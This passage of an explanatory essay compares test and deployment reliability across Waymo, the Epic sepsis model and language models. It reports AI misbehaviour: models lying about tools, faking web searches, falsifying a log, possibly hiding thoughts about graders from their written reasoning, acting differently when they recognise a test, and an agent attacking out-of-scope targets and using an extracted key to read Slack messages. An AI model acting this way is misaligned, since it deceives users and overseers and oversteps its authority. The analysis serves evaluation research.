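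The Army also had little information about how its own batteries were running. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders didn't use portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use them, which is how the error was discovered.

### Waymo's average record and its repeated incidents

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its safety data come from real use, so they should be much more representative than a simulation. Waymo reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The data come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

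The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. That is about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 miles for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

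During the same period, the cars repeatedly made the same mistakes in a few situations, including driving into closed freeway lanes. Waymo lists 13 such incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

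Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic.

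On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles calls the cars an "imminent hazard" and says they repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 service areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

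Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a lasting remedy at the end of the month. The second concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision. The car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for the second problem on 6 November.

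School buses are another recurring problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again before the lights went out. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles, but the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026. Claims Journal reports that in November NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, since most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it was in place.

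### How a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

The crash comparison and the recalls count different kinds of failure. Driving through a construction zone is a failure by the regulator's standard even if the car hits no one. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they don't add to the count of injury crashes.

Even if some of these incidents had injured people, Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes would hardly have changed. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, an average of about 3.4 million miles a week. If the fleet kept that pace in the autumn, the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November happened about once every 1.8 million miles. If one in ten had caused an injury, the overall rate would have risen from about 0.68 to 0.74 injury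 crashes per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to about 80%.

The average also covers every mile the cars drive. A road worker in a closed lane meets the cars only in the situation they handle badly, so the average is a poor measure of the risk to that worker.

Most of the 270 million miles may also be poor evidence about freeway driving. According to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, public freeway rides began in November 2025. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison, with data to December 2025, used human crash rates on surface streets. If the newer version does the same, its benchmark excludes freeway driving. Adding freeways changed the operational profile, and a long record on city streets could not have shown how the cars would respond to a closed freeway ramp.

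At first, freeway closures were missing from most of the record. By October, Waymo knew about them and had changed its software to handle them, so the later incidents need another explanation. The June recall notice describes the changes but not how they were tested. The new software may have handled the closures seen in the spring and failed on different ones, or it may have failed occasionally on familiar ones. The published counts don't show which, because they omit the closures that the cars handled correctly. Eleven failures in 1,100 closures would be a failure probability of 1%, while 11 in 110,000 would be 0.01%. For the same reason, comparing the 13 incidents in the spring with the 11 in the autumn doesn't show whether the update helped.

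The incidents also came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 in the spring happening on two days. All the cars run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same, whereas human drivers make mistakes more independently. Seven cars entering closed lanes on one day may therefore provide little more information about the failure probability than one car would, although they put more people in danger.

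Waymo has dealt with some failures by restricting where its cars drive while it works on a lasting remedy. One example is the pause in freeway driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes another, which followed an incident on 20 April 2026 in which an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA lists the interim remedy as tighter weather limits on driving and updated maps. Such restrictions bring the deployment distribution closer to conditions the cars can already handle, but they don't change how the software responds to a flood or a closed lane.

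### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that regularly calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when it is high. Epic built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

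Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

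| Result at an alert threshold of 6 | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, with an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis, without an alert | 1,709 |
| No sepsis, with an alert | 6,128 |
| No sepsis, without an alert | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

A difference in how common sepsis was at Michigan can't by itself explain the lower AUC. If sepsis became half as common, but the patients with and without it stayed the same in other ways, a larger share of the alerts would be false. The AUC would not change, because it measures how often a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it. The explanation has to involve which patients were in each group, how the researchers defined sepsis, or which of the model's scores they counted.

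Wong and colleagues' main analysis used only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also included scores from the next three hours, the AUC rose sharply to 0.80, within the range that Epic had reported. By that time, doctors may already have ordered tests or antibiotics because they suspected sepsis. A model that relies on those orders can score well without giving doctors any new information.

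Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what counted as a correct and timely warning in the tests. Differences between hospitals may also have contributed, but a study at one university can't separate them from the effects of definition and timing. In 2022, Epic revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training can reduce a mismatch between hospitals, but it doesn't ensure that warnings come early enough to be useful, so hospitals still have to check the timing.

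### Why a collection of failures gives no failure rate

Inquiry boards and auditors investigated Ariane 5 and Patriot because of serious failures. Reused software that works on a new rocket does not prompt an inquiry. With only four misleading test records, the rate of misleading campaigns could be one in ten or one in 10,000, because nobody has counted the campaigns that gave accurate predictions.

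Studying only failures also makes profile differences seem more dangerous than they usually are. Suppose 1,000 systems go into service, all with some difference between their tests and their use, and five fail because of it. Investigators will find a profile difference in every failure, but they can't tell from the failures alone that only 0.5% of the systems with such a difference failed.

The search for causes can exaggerate the effect further. An investigator who knows how a rocket failed can nearly always describe a test that would have caught the fault. Before the launch, that test was one of thousands the engineers might have run. The Ariane board acknowledged that reviews in such a programme resolve thousands of problems, and that design errors of this kind are not easy to detect.

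Accident reports can also make misleading tests seem rarer than they are, because some failures go unnoticed. While a rocket's destruction is obvious, a patient whose sepsis the model missed looks much like any other patient whose sepsis was hard to recognise. Wong and colleagues found the 1,709 missed cases only by comparing the model's scores with hospital records. They chose the model because it was widely used, so their study is less subject to this selection bias than an accident report, but it covers only one model at one university.

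A single accident can disprove a general claim, such as the claim that if software worked on one rocket, it needs no further testing on the next. To estimate how often test campaigns give misleading results, researchers would have to choose a group of systems before knowing their outcomes. An agency could, for example, record the predicted failure probability of every system it approves in a given year and later compare the predictions with field results. The comparison would have to include systems that never had an accident, and someone would need to look for failures that users had not reported.

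## Language models in tests and in deployment

A test set for a language model usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the tests can therefore happen often after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test set to estimate how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to produce a harmful answer. When they forecast the misuse risk from 90,000 prompts using 900, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

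Jones and colleagues' forecasting method accounts for the size of a deployment but assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Their misuse experiments met this assumption by construction. For each of 19 dangerous substances, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it, and the researchers divided these into small "evaluation" sets and large "deployment" sets. Real attackers change their prompts when a model refuses, and other users try new tasks as they learn what a model can do. The researchers leave both kinds of shift to later research. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, but point out that a beta test doesn't deal with changes over time.

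### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues measured that difference for ChatGPT. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
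4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate among the replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

The forecast calculates pfd = Σ pᵢθᵢ using the shares pᵢ from the old model's users and the failure probabilities θᵢ from the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concerned deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Each category has its own rate, so in effect the researchers forecast 20 pfds for each model.

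The OpenAI team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, registered new forecasts, which became the main ones. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the main forecasts were made without knowledge of the results, although they came after the release. The company's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls them pre-registered and does not mention the revision. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured deployment simulation.

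### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared deployment simulation with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Nine of the categories had a set of challenging prompts. Over three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). The prompts were also wrong in the one case that the simulation got wrong. Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so they could not show a change. When smaller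 changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 cases and the prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes were in GPT-5.4, the model with blind forecasts, and the simulation got all four right and the prompts two.

The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

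| Misbehaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

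The largest forecast error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

The simulation was closer than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule penalises errors most heavily for common misbehaviour, and without the category for fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal information from conversations may cause false positives in that category.

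Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In six of the other nine categories, the old rates were more accurate. Using the old rates means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed, and the developer doesn't know before release which categories these will be.

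The evidence that the simulation outperforms the challenging prompts is stronger, but still modest. The simulation gave better rate estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this as confirmed, because they corrected the prompts' estimates after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts, made before the release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

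### Prompt mix and environment fidelity

A forecast can miss because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the service that they use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each kind of misbehaviour. Let A be GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, B its simulated rate on its own users' conversations, and C its real rate. Then

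A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A and B are two sets of conversations in the same simulated environment, so comparing them isolates the effect of the prompt mix. B and C involve the same users, but C is real rather than simulated, so the difference between them shows the effect of the simulation's fidelity.

The prompt mix changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so poor environment fidelity must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. It was also the main source of the other very large errors. The researchers suspect that fidelity was poor mainly because the software that generated the simulated replies differed from ChatGPT's own. They have since changed that software.

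This is encouraging for developers because they can measure B/C before the next release by simulating the model already in use, whereas they can't measure A/B until people start using the new model. However, a small total error doesn't show that both parts were small, since one can raise the forecast while the other lowers it.

More recent conversations might reduce the error from the prompt mix. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, while the GPT-5.4 measurements began on 12 March. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model to the next. This could reflect changes in what people asked, but OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those periods, and the two effects can't be separated in the data.

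### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't run this kind of test on private ChatGPT traffic. The best-known public alternative is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their conversations.

Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates forecast from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An outside researcher would usually also lack the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hiding this from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar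 misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so they were about two years old when OpenAI used them to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But for six categories closely connected with tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

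Reweighting could not supply the long sessions with tools that WildChat lacks. Old prompts can still reveal new kinds of failure in a new model, as long as they give it the opportunity. GPT-5.1, for example, engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it did in real use, although the earlier turns need not contain anything like it.

Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating difficult artificial conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. This agreement is hard to interpret because both methods may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, rather than rare and dangerous ones. The judge might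 also favour models from its developer, OpenAI. Another OpenAI model gave nearly the same ranking when used as the judge, but it could share this bias.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a test set with exactly the right mix of prompts can give the wrong pfd if the model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Let θᵢ be the failure probability for class i in testing and θ′ᵢ the failure probability in deployment. The gap between the two pfds is then

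Σ p′ᵢθ′ᵢ − Σ pᵢθᵢ = Σ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ)θᵢ + Σ p′ᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)

The sum containing p′ᵢ − pᵢ is the effect of a changed profile, which reweighting can correct. The sum containing θ′ᵢ − θᵢ remains even if the profiles are identical. An unrealistic test environment and the model's recognition that it is being tested both contribute to this second sum.

Suppose the model takes a share gᵢ of the test demands in class i for tests, and a share g′ᵢ of the real ones. It fails with probability tᵢ when it believes it is in a test and uᵢ when it does not. If nothing else differs between testing and use,

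θᵢ = gᵢtᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)uᵢ

θ′ᵢ − θᵢ = (gᵢ − g′ᵢ)(uᵢ − tᵢ)

A test result is misleading only if the model believes it is being tested at a different rate in tests than in real use, and if that belief affects its behaviour.

To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

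Suppose g = 0.989 and g′ = 0.0538, and a model fails on one in 1,000 of the demands it classifies as tests and one in 100 of the others. Its failure probability is then 0.0011 in the tests and 0.0095 in use, nearly nine times as high.

The real effect could be much smaller, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question while working. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. At the highest rate, the model in the example would fail only about 1.3 times as often in use as in the tests. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so these rates are a lower limit on how often it recognises one.

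Recognising a test affects behaviour in at least some models. OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the company's o3 model sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this changed how often it misbehaved. During one stage of the model's training, such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of runs in alignment tests, although that stage included no alignment tasks.

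The researchers use *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model. In one test, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between a late stage of that training and the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning.

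Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour either. A model may decide that the test rewards obedience and carry out a harmful instruction, or it may reason that nothing it does in a simulation can cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered the second problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute gave the model hard security problems in a simulated network without saying whether it could use the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the assignment. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the target is fake, the tests exaggerate the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated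 before they did things they were not permitted to do. In the formula, g′ᵢ is above zero and tᵢ is high in this case.

Replayed conversations contain far fewer clues that the model is being tested than traditional tests do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. However, the model was continuing conversations from the period when it was itself deployed, so the experiment can't show whether a new model would notice that a different model had written the earlier replies.

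### Simulating agents and their tools

A model's reply in an ordinary chat depends mainly on the conversation. The actions of an *agent*, which carries out a task by using tools, also depend on files, websites and other programs that change as it works. Recreating all of these for a test is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the damage that the tests are meant to predict.

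Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator could use the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, almost the same as guessing.

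A continuation that looks real to a judge could still contain more or less misbehaviour than a real one, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 repeat tasks it had originally carried out. They found similar rates of misbehaviour in the simulated and real runs.

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany new models. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimates that 0.056% of the model's replies in ChatGPT would break the harassment rules if no other safeguard intervened. It also calls the method "still experimental" and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast misbehaviour in both ChatGPT and internal traffic. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the GPT-5.6 card's observations about misbehaviour came from deployment simulation. A main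 finding was that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

The September 2026 GPT-6 Astra card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed Codex tasks. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the runs are independent, a 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. In one of the flagged Astra runs, a user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

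The models' awareness of being tested complicates this comparison. Astra's chain of thought showed such awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Transformer points out that Astra's true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown test awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. Metagaming in general was about as common in the simulation as in real use. These checks make it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but they rely on what the models wrote.

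Models' recognition of tests is an even greater problem when outsiders design the tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The card also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems from a security benchmark and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while only 0.135% of its replayed Codex tasks had a severe flag. If such problems made up 1% of Sol's tasks and every attack counted as severe, the overall rate would be about 0.69%, roughly five times the rate on the replayed tasks.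 Astra never attacked the target, so the change from Sol to Astra looks much larger on these problems than on the replayed tasks.

### What replayed conversations leave out

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of the service's use. Besides conversations with attachments, Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business customers, other companies' programs that use the models, and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions. The researchers made the same exclusions when they checked the forecasts, so the accuracy they measured doesn't apply to the excluded uses.

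Each simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a new model's answers would change the rest of a conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments compared models that people used in broadly similar ways. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, expects some unknown failures to appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

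The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has barely been tested. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind that OpenAI knew of in the four ChatGPT deployments. The audit would have found it before release, but it was fairly common. The monitor for Codex can underrate misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. When OpenAI removed a category's description from the instructions to imitate an unknown kind, the monitor rated less than half of the severe cases as severe. It rated 95% of them at the next level down or higher, but at that time staff mainly reviewed the cases with the higher ratings.

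Sample size limits how rare a failure can be and still be measured. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen about 5,000 times in a billion, but a sample of 200,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. In 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. If there are at most ten new kinds, and the audit finds every kind that appears ten times or more, the team can be 95% confident that none occurs more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. But ten kinds just below that limit would together affect nearly 29 replies in every 100,000.

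To detect rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results. They recommend separate, targeted tests for dangers that come with new tools.

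## Updating the estimate from field use

Once a system is in service, its developers can observe the deployment distribution directly. They can use their logs to correct each class's share of demands, pᵢ, and its failure probability, θᵢ, in the pfd sum. Counting demands by class often takes little effort because software can do it, but counting failures takes more because someone or something has to judge each response.

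### Learning shares and failure rates from logs

Pietrantuono and colleagues start with rough beliefs about the shares and failure rates, and update them as the log grows. For the shares they use a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. It has one number per class, which works like a count of demands already seen. An assessor with no opinion sets each number to 1. If Nᵢ of the N logged demands belong to class i, and there are m classes, the expected share of class i is then

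(1 + Nᵢ)/(m + N)

For each class's failure probability they use a *Beta distribution*, which has one number for failures and one for successes. If both start at 1 and rᵢ of the class's demands fail, its expected failure probability is

(1 + rᵢ)/(2 + Nᵢ)

Multiplying the two for each class and adding up the results gives the expected pfd.

In one of their invented examples, 4,000 requests in five classes produce five failures. The expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.00265 with the mix of requests the assessor assumed before release and 0.00249 with the logged mix. It would have been 0.00523 if the least reliable class had made up 40% of requests.

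The observed failure rate is 5/4,000, or 0.00125. The estimates are about twice as high because the starting numbers add one imaginary failure to each class. With 50 classes of 80 requests each and no failures, the same starting numbers would give an expected pfd of 0.012. An assessor who divides demands into many classes therefore needs either a long log or better-informed starting numbers.

The researchers tried the method on the five web services mentioned earlier, updating each service's test-based estimate with 2,500 requests from the changed mix. They used another 10,000 requests to determine the "true" pfd. In two further experiments, the mix changed again after the first 2,500 requests, and another 2,500 followed. The table shows the average error across the services, in percentage points.

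| Experiment | Tests only | Updated, using the whole log for the shares | Updated, choosing how much of the log to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change of mix | 2.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Second change, about 30% | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Second change, about 70% | 8.4 | 5.4 | 1.9 |

In the first experiment, updating cut the error to about a fifth of its earlier value, a reduction the paper describes as an order of magnitude. A much simpler method might have done as well. Dividing the number of failures by the 2,500 field requests would also have given a typical error of about half a percentage point, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

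Dividing requests into classes is more useful when the mix changes again, because the assessor can keep each class's old failure rate and re-estimate only its share of requests. But old counts can slow the update. Suppose a class rises from 20% to 60% of requests after the first 800. After another 800, its share estimated from the whole log is still only 40%.

Pietrantuono and colleagues run several Dirichlet distributions, each based on a different length of history. After each batch of requests, they calculate how probable the new counts were under each distribution and keep the one that predicted them best. The ratio of two such probabilities is a *Bayes factor*. A short history usually predicts best just after a change, while a longer one gives steadier estimates when the mix of requests is stable.

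This choice greatly reduced the average error, but one estimate remained poor. After the larger change, the method estimated the pfd of Renku, a language-detection service, at 9.4%, when the true figure was 2.9%. The experiments also ran each setting only once, with randomly generated mixes. Failures were easy to count because response codes revealed them. The log of failures would be much less complete for a chatbot that gives a wrong answer in fluent prose.

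### Small logs and ranges of priors

When there are many classes, the starting numbers can outweigh the data in a small log. Suppose a language-model service has 10,000 classes of request, and 100 of its first 1,000 conversations belong to one class. If every starting number is 1, that class's expected share is 101/11,000, or 0.9%, even though it makes up 10% of the log.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a range of *priors*, or starting beliefs, instead of a single one. They fix only the total weight s of the imaginary demands and allow any division of that weight among the classes. If mₖ of M logged demands belong to class k, its expected share lies between

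mₖ/(s + M) and (mₖ + s)/(s + M)

With s = 2, the class in the example has an expected share of between 10.0% and 10.2%. If the log held only 20 conversations, two of them in this class, the range would be 9.1% to 18.2%. This range reflects only the choice of prior and leaves out sampling error, which is larger here. Two conversations out of 20 are compatible with a true share of about 1% to 32%, at 95% confidence.

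The researchers also use ranges of priors for failure probabilities, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did for single models. In their case study, three language models read web pages about nine chemicals and listed the official hazard statements, and a majority vote combined the answers. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, and its estimated probability of failure on demand ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%. But the 90 runs included ten on each chemical, and when the researchers counted each chemical once, the range widened to 0.4% to 34%.

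The case study used an assumed share of 20% for demands involving chemicals with a single hazard statement, so it did not test the formula for learning shares from a log. Letting this share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range for the voting system's pfd from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Testing the models more would therefore have narrowed the range more than collecting better data on use.

### Measuring a change in exposure

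A fleet's performance can get worse even if it handles every kind of task as well as before. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, measure the change in exposure as

½ × Σ |current share of class i − share of class i at release|

This is the total variation distance between the old and new mixes of classes. It is 0 if the mix has not changed and 1 if the two mixes have no class in common. The example has four classes of task.

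| Class | Success rate | Share at release | Current share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 95% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 86% | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| **Overall success** | | **96.2%** | **94.25%** |

The measure is ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0), or 0.20. Although neither the software nor the hardware has changed, the failure rate has risen by about half, from 3.8% to 5.75%, and the fleet no longer meets a 95% success target.

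The measure doesn't show whether a change is harmful, since tasks may have moved between classes with equal success rates. In a small log, the mix can also appear to change by chance. In this example, the measure would average about 0.06 with 100 logged tasks even if the mix hadn't changed.

Yang and colleagues warn that a monitor of sensor statistics may miss a change in exposure, partly because different tasks can produce similar readings. For example, a robot's cameras may see nearly the same aisle whether it is carrying books or glassware. Familiar conditions can also start to coincide. Suppose a warehouse has low light during 10% of tasks and partly hidden shelves during 10%. If these conditions are independent, they coincide in 1% of tasks. If a new schedule makes them always coincide, that share rises to 10%, but separate monitors of light and shelf visibility still report 10% each.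 With a success rate of 78% when both conditions are present and 97% otherwise, as in another of Yang and colleagues' examples, overall success would fall from 96.8% to 95.1%. To detect such changes, the operator has to log which tasks the robot did and under what combination of conditions.

Developers can combine such measures with observed outcomes when deciding whether to act. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested this on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. A rule based on both changes in the applicants' data and the accuracy of earlier predictions cut retraining costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. The researchers assigned these costs as weights rather than measuring actual spending.

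### Staged release

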